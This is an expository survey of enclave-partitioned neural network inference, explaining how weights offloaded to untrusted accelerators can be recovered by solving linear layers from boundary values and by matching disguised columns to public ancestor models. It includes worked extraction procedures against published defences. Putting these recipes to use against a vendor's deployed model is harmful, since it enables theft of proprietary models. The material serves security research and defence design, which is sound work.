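# Shielding activation functions together with adjacent linear layers in enclave-partitioned neural networks

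## How a network is split between an enclave and an untrusted accelerator

Enclave-partitioned inference runs a neural network on a device whose owner should be able to use the network but not copy it. A neural network is a chain of numerical operations, mostly multiplications by large tables of learned numbers called weights. Part of the chain runs inside an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the device's owner and operating system cannot read. The rest runs on an accelerator, a fast graphics or neural processor (GPU or NPU) whose memory the owner and operating system can read.

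Many systems keep only the activation functions, the small nonlinear steps between multiplications, in the enclave and run every multiplication outside it. This leaves the weights accessible, in some form, to the person the vendor wants to keep them from. One remedy is to move some of the multiplications into the enclave with the activation functions. How much this helps depends on which operations are grouped there and which values still cross the enclave boundary.

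### Models on other people's hardware

Vendors sometimes ship a model that they would rather keep on their own servers. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives several reasons. Some companies will not send confidential data to an outside provider, cars and robots need responses faster than a remote server can provide, and phones now have their own AI chips. The model may have cost millions of dollars to train, and the vendor no longer controls it once it is on the device.

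Copying an unprotected model takes little skill. An attacker can unpack the app and look for files with endings such as .tflite. *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun et al., 2020) cites an earlier survey of apps in which 41 percent of the models were stored in plaintext. Encrypting the file does not help much, because the app has to decrypt the model to run it, and the attacker can then dump it from memory. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026), a review of attacks on mobile AI, judges such run-time attacks practical when attackers run the app on a device they own and have modified for the purpose. Spying on somebody else's phone is a much stronger assumption, but it isn't needed here because the attacker owns the device. Among the 71 works reviewed in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026), about half of the defences address theft of intellectual property, compared with a quarter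 of the attacks.

### What an enclave protects, and why it is slow

The usual enclave on phones is Arm TrustZone. It divides the processor into a secure world and a normal world, and a memory controller blocks normal-world software from accessing eight contiguous regions of physical memory (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *TZ-LLM*). Intel SGX similarly protects part of a program's memory on Intel processors.

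*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how to load a secret model into an enclave. The enclave first sends the vendor's server a signed report identifying the code inside it, a procedure called remote attestation. If the server accepts the report, the device downloads the encrypted model and the enclave receives the decryption key directly, so the device's owner only handles ciphertext.

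Running the whole network inside the enclave would be the simplest protection, but it is very slow. On a typical phone, programs in TrustZone can use the ordinary processor cores but not the NPU, and they have very little memory. The board that Sun and colleagues used had 14 MB available to TrustZone, while the image classifier AlexNet needs 242 MB. In *FlexServe*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on a 128-token prompt. The computation before the first token of output took 1.94 seconds on the NPU in the normal world and 30.06 seconds on the CPU in TrustZone.

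According to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), some graphics processors now have their own enclaves, but mature support is largely confined to recent NVIDIA server chips. In June 2024, an H100, one of those server chips, cost about $30,000, while a consumer RTX 4090 cost less than $2,000 (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *TEESlice*). Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues have each built ways to give a phone's secure world temporary use of its NPU, but these require changes to system software that an app vendor would struggle to make alone. Without such changes, the accelerator is fast but untrusted, and the vendor has to decide which parts of the network to run on it.

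### Where to cut a four-layer network

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and may add a constant, called the bias. Convolutions, which slide a small filter of weights across an image, are also linear because each output is a weighted sum of inputs. Without the bias, a linear layer $f$ satisfies $f(u+v) = f(u) + f(v)$.

An activation function is a fixed nonlinear function that the network applies between linear layers. The simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; GELU and SiLU are smoother alternatives. These functions usually have no weights, so they contain nothing to steal. The network still needs them, because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one: $W_2(W_1x) = (W_2W_1)x$.

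Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, compare partitioning schemes on a toy network with the layers Conv1, ReLU1, Conv2 and ReLU2. With $x$ for the input and $y$ for the output, and ignoring biases, it computes

$$h_1 = W_1x,\qquad a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1),\qquad h_2 = W_2a_1,\qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2).$$

A boundary is a point where values pass between enclave and accelerator. A run of consecutive layers inside the enclave with no boundary between them is a shielded block, and the values between two layers of one block are hidden activations, which never leave it. The main placements look like this on the toy network:

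| Placement | Inside the enclave | Values going in | Values coming out | Weights left outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layers | Conv2, ReLU2 | $a_1$ | $y$ | $W_1$ |
| First layers | Conv1, ReLU1 | $x$ | $a_1$ | $W_2$ |
| Activations only | ReLU1, ReLU2 | $h_1$, $h_2$ | $a_1$, $y$ | $W_1$, $W_2$ |
| A linear layer with its activations | ReLU1, Conv2, ReLU2 | $h_1$ | $y$ | $W_1$ |

Real systems exist for each of these ideas. In the configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested, DarkneTZ shields the final classification layer and Serdab shields the first four layers. ShadowNet, an activation-only design, keeps the activation functions in the enclave and offloads every linear layer to the accelerator. SOTER shields a random fifth of the layers and multiplies the offloaded ones by a secret number. Zhang and colleagues draw SOTER on the toy network with ReLU1 and Conv2 in the enclave, which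 is the last row of the table without its final activation. They also test a scheme that splits individual layers and keeps the largest 1 percent of the weights in the enclave.

With only four layers, the last row looks much like the first. They differ in a deep network, where a block of this kind sits somewhere in the middle, with offloaded linear layers on both sides, and outputs another intermediate value instead of the network's answer. In the four-layer example, the block hides both $a_1$ and $h_2$, while the activation-only design hides nothing unless the enclave scrambles the values before they leave it.

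### Why designers settled on activations only

One reason to keep only the activation functions in the enclave is that the accelerator then does nearly all the computation and stores nearly all the parameters. Li and colleagues put nonlinear layers at less than 5 percent of a network's computation, citing Tramèr and Boneh's *Slalom* (2018). *Slalom* itself measured about 1.5 percent for the image classifier VGG16 on a single processor thread. For MobileNet, a network designed for phones, Sun and colleagues report that linear layers account for around 95 percent of the parameters and 99 percent of the running time.

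The other attraction is mathematical. Suppose the enclave wants the accelerator to compute $Wx$ without revealing $x$. It draws a vector of secret random numbers $r$, the mask, and sends out $x+r$. The accelerator returns $W(x+r)$, and the enclave subtracts the correction term $Wr$:

$$W(x+r) - Wr = Wx.$$

The result is exact, and the accelerator's owner has seen only $x+r$ and $W(x+r)$. For the mask to hide $x$ completely, the arithmetic has to take place in a finite set of numbers. Tramèr and Boneh round all values to integers and compute modulo the prime $2^{24}-3$, which costs less than half a percentage point of accuracy on the models they evaluate. In that setting a uniformly random $r$ makes $x+r$ uniformly random too, whatever $x$ was. A mask that is fresh, uniform and never reused is a one-time pad, the textbook case of unbreakable encryption. (Slalom generates its masks from a short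 secret seed, so its guarantee rests on the quality of the generator.)

Nothing similar works for ReLU. If the input is $x=-3$ and the mask is $r=5$, the accelerator would return $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+r)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2)=2$. Subtracting $\mathrm{ReLU}(5)=5$ gives $-3$, but the right answer is 0. The enclave must remove the mask before every activation function and add a new one afterwards, because only the enclave can do this safely. The activations therefore run inside the enclave, while the linear layers can run on the accelerator, which is also the split that saves the most computation.

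Li and colleagues see the effect in the history of the field. Before 2021, most systems cut the network once, into an inner and an outer part. Later systems cut it in many places, usually around the nonlinear layers, because existing encryption and verification methods could then cover what they sent outside. Five of the twelve earlier systems that Mao and colleagues tabulate keep exactly the nonlinear layers in the enclave. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in language models, where the enclave handles normalisation, softmax and the activation function while the accelerator does the matrix products.

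The 5 percent figure makes these designs look somewhat better than they are, because it covers arithmetic but not traffic, and an activation-only design sends data across the boundary at every activation. Tramèr and Boneh report over 50 MB of communication for one pass through VGG16. Computing the correction term $Wr$ also takes as much work as computing $Wx$, so the enclave has to prepare it in advance. Saini and colleagues broke a design that reduced this work by reusing its masks.

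### From hiding the user's data to hiding the model

Tramèr and Boneh's Slalom, which introduced this split, was designed to keep a client's data private from a cloud service, not to stop a device's owner from copying a model. For example, a client might send a private photograph to a server for classification. The photograph must be hidden from the server's operator, but the weights need not be, because either the operator owns the model or the model is public. The client encrypts the photograph and sends it to an enclave on the server, and the enclave masks every value that it passes to the server's GPU.

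The client also needs to know that the answer is right, so the enclave checks the GPU's matrix products with a randomised test due to Freivalds. To check a claimed product $C = AB$, it picks a random vector $s$ and compares $Cs$ with $A(Bs)$. For $n\times n$ matrices, this takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, compared with about $n^3$ to compute the product by the ordinary method. With both protections on, Slalom ran 4 to 11 times faster than the same network entirely inside SGX. The weights were unencrypted on the GPU, and the paper states that Slalom "does not try to hide the model weights from the untrusted processor".

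On a phone, the owner supplies $x$ and reads $y$, so neither is a secret, and the vendor instead wants to protect the weights. The masking identity conceals $x$, but the accelerator still needs $W$ to do the multiplication. Slalom's proof of input privacy is sound but doesn't cover the weights, so Zhang and colleagues left Slalom out of their tests of model protection.

Sun and colleagues used the same split in ShadowNet but also disguised the weights. The system applies a secret transformation to each weight matrix before offloading it, and the enclave undoes the effect on the output. This correction has to take little computation. Adding a fully random matrix $R$ to $W$ would conceal it well, but the enclave would then have to compute $xR$ to correct the result, and Zhou and colleagues point out that this takes as much work as computing $xW$. Practical disguises therefore have some simple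 structure, which an attacker can try to find.

ShadowNet also keeps the masks, but uses them instead to stop the owner from reading intermediate values, which could help the owner work out the weights. It leaves the network's input and final output unmasked because the owner already has both.

### What the attacker has, and what counts as success

Most papers on model protection assume that the owner can read all memory outside the enclave, including the offloaded weights and every value that crosses a boundary, and can run the model on inputs of their choosing. Papers differ on whether the owner may also interfere. Zhou and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" owner who records everything but follows the protocol. Saini and colleagues assume an attacker who can also intercept and modify the traffic. This matters because, as Li and colleagues explain, an attacker can slightly change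 a value returning to the enclave, observe how the next value to come out changes, and gradually infer what happens in between. An attack that needs only passive recording therefore exposes a more serious weakness than one that needs tampering, and testing a defence only against passive attackers is less demanding.

Researchers also usually assume the enclave itself is secure, with no leaks through timing, power use or physical probing. This is a generous assumption when the attacker has physical possession of the device. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks, though they note that TrustZone does not encrypt its memory. Li and colleagues exclude them because they think such attacks take too much effort to be worthwhile. The published results are therefore about how the network is split, and a vendor has to judge the hardware separately.

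Another common assumption is that the attacker knows the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers). That seems fair, since much of it is visible in the offloaded part. Often the attacker also has the public ancestor, the pretrained model that the vendor fine-tuned on private data. Fine-tuning tends to change weights only a little, so the ancestor's weights are a strong hint about the disguised ones. Some models have no public ancestor, but attacks don't always need one. Saini and colleagues, for example, recover secrets using only algebra.

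Some attacks aim to recover the exact weights, but more often the attacker settles for a surrogate model, a copy that performs about as well as the original. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker starts from the public model from which the protected one was derived, copies in any weights that the split exposes or that the attacker can decode, and trains the result on the protected model's answers to a limited number of queries. Lower surrogate accuracy indicates a more effective defence.

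The surrogate's accuracy can be compared with two baselines. With no protection, the attacker takes the model itself. In the black-box baseline, the whole network runs inside the enclave and the attacker sees only the final outputs. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the unprotected model scores 83.72 percent and the black-box surrogate 24.38 percent. A partition reveals little more than the outputs do if its surrogate scores near 24 percent, and protects hardly anything if the surrogate scores in the seventies.

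The black-box baseline covers only attackers who make few queries. Zhang and colleagues limit the attacker to queries amounting to less than 1 percent of the training data, which means fewer than 500 for CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 training images. They note that stealing a model through its outputs usually takes tens of thousands of queries. A device owner with enough time could make that many, and no arrangement of layers inside the enclave would prevent it.

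## Why a single linear layer can be solved for from what crosses the boundary

Stealing a model through its final outputs takes many queries because the attacker sees only the end of a long calculation. A boundary in the middle of the network exposes intermediate values as well. If a shielded block contains a single linear layer and the attacker can read its inputs and outputs, every inference yields equations in which the layer's weights are the only unknowns.

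In the TEESlice paper, Li and colleagues describe an enclave that shields one convolution but leaves its input and output unprotected. An attacker can collect input-output pairs and solve a linear equation for the weights. The paper argues this without running an experiment, but the algebra is short enough to check by hand.

### Solving for the weights

Let the layer compute $y = Wx + b$, where $x$ contains $d$ numbers. Each entry of $y$ comes from one neuron, which has its own $d$ weights and one bias. That makes $d+1$ unknowns per neuron, and each input-output pair supplies one equation for every neuron at once. The attacker writes $d+1$ pairs side by side:

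$$\begin{bmatrix} W & b \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x^{(1)} & \cdots & x^{(d+1)} \\ 1 & \cdots & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} y^{(1)} & \cdots & y^{(d+1)} \end{bmatrix}.$$

The square matrix of inputs has an inverse exactly when the inputs are affinely independent. For three inputs in two dimensions, this means they don't lie on one line. Multiplying both sides of the equation by the inverse gives every weight and bias in the layer. The number of input-output pairs needed depends only on the input dimension $d$, not on the number of neurons in the layer.

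Take a layer with two inputs and the secret values

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{bmatrix},\qquad b = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ -2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The inputs $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ produce the outputs $(1,-2)$, $(3,-1)$ and $(0,1)$. The first output is $b$. Subtracting it from the second gives $(2,1)$, the first column of $W$, and subtracting it from the third gives $(-1,3)$, the second column. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), use the same subtraction on a purely linear network as an introductory case before attacking deeper networks through their final outputs.

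Convolutions are even easier to solve, because each position of the filter on the image gives another equation for the same unknowns. A 3×3 filter over 64 channels has 576 weights and a bias, and one image with a 32×32 output gives 1,024 equations for those 577 unknowns. Language models apply each linear layer separately to every token (a word or piece of a word), so each token gives an input-output pair. A layer with 4,096 inputs needs at least 4,097 tokens, or 33 prompts of 128 tokens. These counts are theoretical and assume that the inputs vary enough for the equations to be independent.

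### Adding a ReLU

A block usually has an activation function after the linear layer, so the attacker sees the activation's output instead of $Wx+b$. ReLU makes the attack harder because it discards information. In the example above, the same three inputs now produce $(1,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The attacker can tell from the second neuron's two zeros only that its value before the ReLU was zero or negative both times. But a positive output is exactly the neuron's value before the ReLU, so the attacker can build the equations from positive outputs alone.

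For the second neuron, the inputs $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(3,0)$ work. They produce 1, 2 and 1, so

$$w_2 + \beta = 1,\qquad w_1 + w_2 + \beta = 2,\qquad 3w_1 + \beta = 1,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the neuron's weights and $\beta$ is its bias. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $w_1 = 1$. The third then gives $\beta = -2$, and the first gives $w_2 = 3$. The first neuron needs a different set, such as $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which produce 1, 3 and 2. In general the attacker needs $d+1$ affinely independent inputs that make a given neuron positive, so a neuron that is positive half the time takes roughly twice as many pairs. A neuron that never fires stays unknown, but the attacker can replace it with a zero.

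Potluri and Aysu, in *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain* (2021), ran this kind of recovery on a simulated AI chip. Their attacker reads the ReLU outputs through the scan chain, a circuit that lets testers inspect a chip's internal registers, rather than at an enclave boundary. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they set every input to zero except one. The neuron's output stayed at zero until that input reached 0.61, then rose linearly. At an input of 1.4, well inside the linear part, they changed the input slightly and divided the change in output by the change in input. This gave the weight, 0.0385, which let them calculate the bias, −0.0236.

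Reading the intermediate values let the attack recover each of a network's roughly 100,000 parameters to within about $2\times10^{-15}$, using about 43,000 queries. The attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, which uses only final outputs, took about 3 million queries on the same architecture and was less accurate.

### Activations before the layer, and other functions after it

An activation function before the linear layer does not prevent this attack. In the toy network's block of ReLU1, Conv2 and ReLU2, the attacker sees $h_1$ go in and can compute $a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)$ outside the enclave. This leaves a linear layer with a known input and a ReLU after it, which is the problem just solved. The attacker recovers $W_2$ from the positive entries of $y$ and can then compute $h_2$, even though $a_1$ and $h_2$ never leave the enclave.

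The older activation functions sigmoid and tanh are easier for the attacker than ReLU because every output comes from exactly one input. For a sigmoid output $y$, the value before the activation is $\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$, so the attacker can compute it and solve the layer as in the base case. Jiang, Potluri and Ho, in *Scalable Scan-Chain-Based Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), tested this on 14 simulated digit recognisers, again reading the activations through a scan chain. They fed in random inputs, inverted the sigmoids and solved every layer by least squares, the standard method for finding the best fit to a set of linear equations.

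Most of the networks Jiang and colleagues tested had 784 inputs and no wider layer, and 785 queries were enough to copy them. The copies matched the original's accuracy in 12 of the 14 cases and came within one percentage point in the other two. The same queries worked for every layer because each query produces a readable input and output at each one. Jiang and colleagues left ReLU to future work.

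GELU and SiLU, which are common in language models, fall between these cases. As its input falls below zero, GELU dips to about −0.17 and then rises back towards zero, so an output of −0.154 could have come from an input of −0.5 or −1.05. SiLU has a similar dip. Each positive output comes from only one input, so the attacker can keep the positive outputs, as with ReLU, and use the negative ones to check the answer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) discusses another ambiguity of these functions, over the sign of a neuron's weights, in chains of linear layers and activations. That ambiguity doesn't arise when the attacker can read the activation's output, because only a positive input gives a positive output.

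Some blocks also contain a normalisation step, which rescales the values to keep them in a convenient range. Batch normalisation, common in image models, uses a fixed mean and variance after training. Mao and colleagues show that it is then another linear operation and can be merged with the convolution before it. The attacker recovers the merged weights, which work as well as the originals.

Layer normalisation, common in language models, subtracts the mean of the values it receives and divides by their standard deviation. If it follows the linear layer, the attacker sees that layer's output only up to an unknown shift and scale, which differ for each input. If the attacker knows the normalisation's learned parameters and the layer is wide, a few extra input-output pairs are enough to determine $W$ and $b$ up to one overall scale and a shift shared by all neurons. A copy with the wrong scale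 or shift still works, because the normalisation removes both. If the normalisation comes before the linear layer, the attacker can absorb its learned parameters into $W$ and $b$ and solve for the combination.

Softmax, which turns a classifier's scores $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, hides only a shared shift. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_k} = z_i - z_k,$$

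and this difference is linear in the layer's input. With $d+1$ pairs, the attacker can therefore find how each neuron's weights differ from those of one reference neuron. Adding the same weights to every neuron would leave the probabilities unchanged, so nothing useful is missing. The enclave can block this particular route by returning only the winning label instead of the probabilities.

### Disguising the weights is not enough

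The attack also works when the linear layer is outside the enclave. An activation-only design that offloads disguised weights can still reveal the true ones if the enclave releases an activation's output in plaintext. Mao and colleagues point out that the attacker can then infer the activation's input, which is the true output of the preceding linear layer, and solve for that layer's weights and biases.

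The attacker already has that layer's plaintext input, either from the previous activation or, for the first layer, from the network's own input, and so gets the true weights without undoing the disguise. Mao and colleagues cite Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov for the solving step rather than testing it themselves. They conclude that activation functions need protection even though they contain no weights.

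Whether a layer can be solved for therefore depends on how many linear layers lie between one readable value and the next, wherever those layers run. In the usual threat model for disguised weights, described by Zhou and colleagues, the accelerator has the released input, the disguised matrix and their product, but the corrected output stays in the enclave. The product gives an attacker no new information, since anyone with the input and the disguised matrix can compute it. To recover the true weights, an attacker has to defeat the disguise, or the masks on the values, instead of solving for a layer directly.

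### Varied inputs and small rounding errors

Plaintext values at both ends are the main requirement. The inputs also have to vary in every direction, and rounding errors have to be small. These two conditions interact. Suppose each output carries an independent error of typical size $\varepsilon$, and the layer's inputs vary by a standard deviation $s$ along some direction. A standard least-squares calculation puts the error in the recovered weights along that direction, after $n$ pairs, at about

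$$\frac{\varepsilon}{s\sqrt{n}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $s = 1$ and 100 pairs, the error is 0.0001. Activations from ordinary images or text are often correlated, which can make the error larger. If two inputs to the layer nearly always rise and fall together, their sum may vary a lot while their difference varies by only 0.01. The error along the direction of the difference is then 100 times larger, and the attacker needs 10,000 times as many pairs to bring it back to 0.0001. If the difference never changes, the attacker can't determine the layer's weights along that direction from any number of pairs.

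An attacker doesn't need the exact weights to make a working copy. If a layer's inputs barely vary in some direction, an error in the weights along that direction barely affects the output. In one of the digit recognisers that Jiang and colleagues attacked, most sigmoids in the deeper layers stayed close to 0 or 1. The equations for the third layer had rank 46 when a unique solution needed 65, so many sets of weights fitted equally well. They picked the set with the smallest overall size, and the copy still matched the original's 97.21 percent accuracy. Even with 550 queries, too few to determine the first layer, the copies reached about 90 percent accuracy for most architectures.

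Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, faced a worse version of the same problem in two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. Instead of enclaves, they attacked cryptographic protocols in which the server encrypts the linear layers but lets the user see the activations, shuffled differently for every query. To match up the shuffled values, they repeated one prompt and relied on tiny random rounding errors to make each run slightly different. The resulting activations were nearly identical, which made them very poor data for solving linear equations.

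They compensated by making 16 times as many queries as the largest layer dimension, or 32,768 for Pythia-70m. They also ignored directions with too little variation to give a stable answer. They estimated a cost of under a dollar per model at commercial prices. The raw copy of GPT-2 had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) of 47.92, compared with 21.11 for the original. After at most six minutes of further training, the copy reached 21.15. An attacker at an unmasked enclave boundary would probably need fewer queries, because they would see the values in their proper order and could use varied prompts.

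Rounding can make it harder to solve for the weights even when the inputs vary. Potluri and Aysu simulated double-precision arithmetic, which is much finer than the low-precision numbers in many on-device models. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) reports recovering the whole first layer of a small network running inside an SGX enclave. The equations in that attack come from a side channel, a kind of leak that most partitioning papers assume is absent, but the solving step is similar and needs at least one equation per unknown. Some neurons were harder to solve, which the paper says may be due to limited numerical precision, particularly where weights were very small or differed greatly in size. It suggests adding more equations, which requires more queries.

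Collecting more input-output pairs can average out independent noise added on purpose, just as it averages out rounding. BAYHENN, a 2019 privacy system, let users see the intermediate outputs of several noisy versions of a network, on the theory that the noise would hide the exact weights. Wong, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Model with Error*, recovered all the parameters of a single-layer BAYHENN model while following its protocol.

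### If the attacker can change the values

None of this requires tampering. But without tampering, the device's owner can choose only the network's input, not the values that reach a deeper layer, and this can seriously limit the attack. To isolate one weight in a second layer, Potluri and Aysu had to search for an input that activated exactly one neuron in the first. When Jiang and colleagues ran that method on a five-layer network, the search failed for a whole layer, and the copy's accuracy was only 11.35 percent.

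An owner who can overwrite the values entering the enclave can recover the layer directly, without a search. If the block begins with its linear layer, the owner can send in all zeros to read off the bias, then send a 1 in each position in turn and subtract the bias to get each column of $W$. The correlation between natural activations no longer matters, and larger injected values make rounding errors relatively smaller. If a ReLU follows the layer, the owner starts from inputs that make the neuron positive and changes one input at a time.

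Enclaves can try to detect tampering. Li and colleagues describe systems that send the accelerator the same computation several times at random intervals and stop if the answers differ. An attacker can get past this check by recognising the repeated input and altering its result in the same way each time. The usual countermeasure is to add a fresh mask to each input so that identical inputs look different. Even if a check caught every alteration, a passive attacker could still solve for a single linear layer whose inputs and outputs are in plaintext. Tampering may only save effort, since Wong and colleagues could extend their attack on BAYHENN to a whole network either by breaking the protocol or by following it and making more queries.

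## Disguising the offloaded weights, and how the disguises were undone

ShadowNet is one of many designs that disguise the weights before offloading them. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists eight such designs and uses a single attack to break the five it tests. Two of the three untested designs use the same disguise as one of those five. The paper also proposes a new design, ArrowCloak, which other researchers broke about a year later.

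### What the enclave can afford to undo

Papers on disguises usually write the input first, as $XW$, so each row of $X$ is one token and each column of $W$ holds the weights of one neuron. The vendor disguises $W$ as $\widetilde W$, the accelerator returns $X\widetilde W$, and the enclave must recover $XW$ from this. For $m$ tokens and an $n\times n$ matrix, computing $XW$ directly takes $mn^2$ multiplications. Zhou and colleagues require the enclave's work to be negligible by comparison, and most designs keep it to around $mn$ multiplications. In the language model BERT-Base, where $n$ is 768, that is about 768 times fewer.

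Suppose the vendor multiplies the weights by a secret invertible matrix $T$, so that $\widetilde W = WT$. The enclave can recover $XW$ by multiplying the offloaded result $X\widetilde W$ by $T^{-1}$. If $T^{-1}$ is dense and has no pattern to exploit, this again takes about $mn^2$ multiplications, so offloading saves nothing. The vendor can reduce this work by choosing $T$ so that $T^{-1}$ is almost all zeros. In the simplest case, each row and each column of $T$ has exactly one non-zero entry, so $T$ only rescales and reorders the columns of $W$.

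The vendor could instead add a secret matrix $R$, so that $\widetilde W = W + R$, and the enclave would subtract $XR$. The enclave cannot prepare $XR$ in advance, because $X$ is different every time. Computing $XR$ takes little computation if $R$ is sparse (mostly zeros) or has low rank. A low-rank matrix is a product $AB^\top$ in which $A$ and $B$ have only a few columns each, say $r$. The enclave computes $XA$ and multiplies the small result by $B^\top$, which takes about $2mnr$ multiplications. At rank one, every column of $R$ is a multiple of the same vector.

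Zhou and colleagues timed the enclave's correction for each of these disguises on one BERT-Base layer with 768 tokens:

| Disguise | Weights on the accelerator | Correction inside the enclave | Time for the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | $WD$ | Divide each column by its secret factor | 0.87 ms |
| Reordering | $W\Pi$ | Put the columns back in order | 4.12 ms |
| Sparse mask | $W+S$ | Subtract $XS$ | 7.43 ms |
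| Low-rank mask, rank 1 to 4 | $W+AB^\top$ | Subtract $(XA)B^\top$ | 3.05 to 9.51 ms |

The GPU did the multiplication in about a quarter of a millisecond, so even these light corrections are slow by comparison.

### The published formulas

SOTER's disguise is the simplest. It multiplies all the weights in an offloaded layer by one secret number $\mu$, which it changes periodically:

$$\widetilde W = \mu W.$$

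TSQP is for quantised networks, which store weights as small integers together with a scale factor $s$. It keeps the scale factor in the enclave and offloads

$$\widetilde W = W_{\text{dissim}}/s,$$

where $W_{\text{dissim}}$ is a version of the weights that the vendor has trained to look unlike the public ancestor. TransLinkGuard, a design for language models, only reorders.

In the table of formulas that Wang and colleagues compiled, ShadowNet rescales and reorders the weights and also adds a mask $F$. Written for columns, this is

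$$\widetilde W = WD\Pi + F.$$

ShadowNet's mask is dense, so computing $XF$ in the enclave would be as slow as computing $XW$, and the accelerator computes it instead. Zhou and colleagues point out that some information about the mask must therefore leave the enclave, and that an attacker can use it. Without the mask, only rescaling and reordering protect the weights.

Xiong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LoRO*, avoid the problem with a mask that changes every weight but has low rank:

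$$\widetilde W = W + AB^\top.$$

The enclave can undo this by itself. Xiong and colleagues report that inference is about 75 times faster than running the model in the enclave, and that attackers' surrogate models are less than a third as accurate as those built against earlier schemes.

GroupCover takes a more expensive approach. It sorts the columns into $k$ groups $W^{(1)},\dots,W^{(k)}$ and mixes each group with its own secret matrix before reordering everything:

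$$\widetilde W = \big[\,W^{(1)}A_1,\ \dots,\ W^{(k)}A_k\,\big]\Pi.$$

Undoing GroupCover's disguise takes $mn^2/k$ multiplications. With four groups, the enclave would do a quarter of the work that was meant to be offloaded. Wang and colleagues left GroupCover out of their tests because of this overhead, so they did not try the attack that broke the lower-overhead schemes on it.

### Matching columns to the public ancestor

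Rescaling and reordering leave the direction of every column unchanged, as a small example shows. Suppose the public ancestor and the vendor's fine-tuned weights are

$$W_{\text{pre}} = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 4 & -3 \end{bmatrix},\qquad W = \begin{bmatrix} 3.1 & 4.1 \\ 3.9 & -2.8 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The vendor doubles the first column, halves the second and swaps them. The accelerator then holds

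$$\widetilde W = \begin{bmatrix} 2.05 & 6.2 \\ -1.4 & 7.8 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The attacker can detect the column swap by comparing the columns' directions, even though no number in this matrix appears in the other two. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two columns, is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The first disguised column has a similarity of 0.04 with the ancestor's first column and 0.999 with its second. The second disguised column has a similarity of 0.9996 with the ancestor's first column and 0.03 with its second.

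To undo the rescaling, the attacker assumes that fine-tuning has hardly changed each column's length. The ancestor's first column has length 5 and its disguised counterpart has length 9.96, so the attacker multiplies the latter by 0.502 and gets $(3.11, 3.91)$. This estimate is much closer to the true column, $(3.1, 3.9)$, than the public $(3, 4)$ is, because the disguised column still reflects the changes from the vendor's training.

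ArrowMatch, the attack by Wang and colleagues, does this for every column in the model. It then briefly trains the result on labels collected by querying the protected model, using less than 1 percent as many examples as the vendor's training set contains. The matching step works because fine-tuning barely changes the columns' directions. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular, a fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006 from the pre-trained column it came from and 0.80 from the next closest column.

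ArrowMatch recovered at least 99.98 percent of the column order in the models with reported results. For ViT-Base, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, the surrogates scored 89.50 percent against ShadowNet, 87.77 percent against SOTER and 86.77 percent against TSQP. An attacker with the unprotected model would score 92.76 percent, and the black-box surrogate scored 44.08 percent. SOTER protected the model slightly better than ShadowNet because it keeps a fifth of the weights in the enclave. TSQP's special training also helped a little, but the vendor cannot move the weights far from the ancestor without making the model less accurate.

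These schemes had looked secure partly because earlier papers often tested them with a much weaker attack, in which the attacker starts training directly from the disguised weights. On the same ViT task, that attack scored 1 to 3 percent against the three schemes. Scrambled weights are a worse starting point than the public ancestor, which any attacker could download, so this test mostly shows that the weights have been scrambled.

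### ArrowCloak and its hardness argument

ArrowCloak tries to hide the directions without much more work for the enclave. It first builds a secret vector $v$ by adding up the columns of $W$ with random coefficients. Each column $w_i$ then gets its own secret scale $p_i$ and its own secret multiple $q_i$ of $v$:

$$\widetilde w_i = p_iw_i + q_iv.$$

Finally, ArrowCloak shuffles the columns. To correct the result, the enclave reverses the shuffle and the scaling and subtracts multiples of $Xv$. Computing $Xv$ takes only $mn$ multiplications. On a computer with Intel SGX and an older graphics card, Wang and colleagues ran the 1.5-billion-parameter language model GPT2-XL in 6.4 seconds with ArrowCloak, compared with 23.3 seconds entirely in the enclave. Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch's surrogates were on average only 1.10 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 1.65 times against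 the best earlier disguise for each task.

They also gave a theoretical argument, based on a problem called Learning with Errors (LWE). In LWE, an attacker sees a random matrix $A$ and a vector $b = As + e$, computed modulo some number, where $e$ is a set of small random errors. The task is to find $s$. Cryptographers believe this is hard and have built many encryption schemes on it. If $H$ stands for the whole secret transformation, so that $\widetilde W = WH$, then

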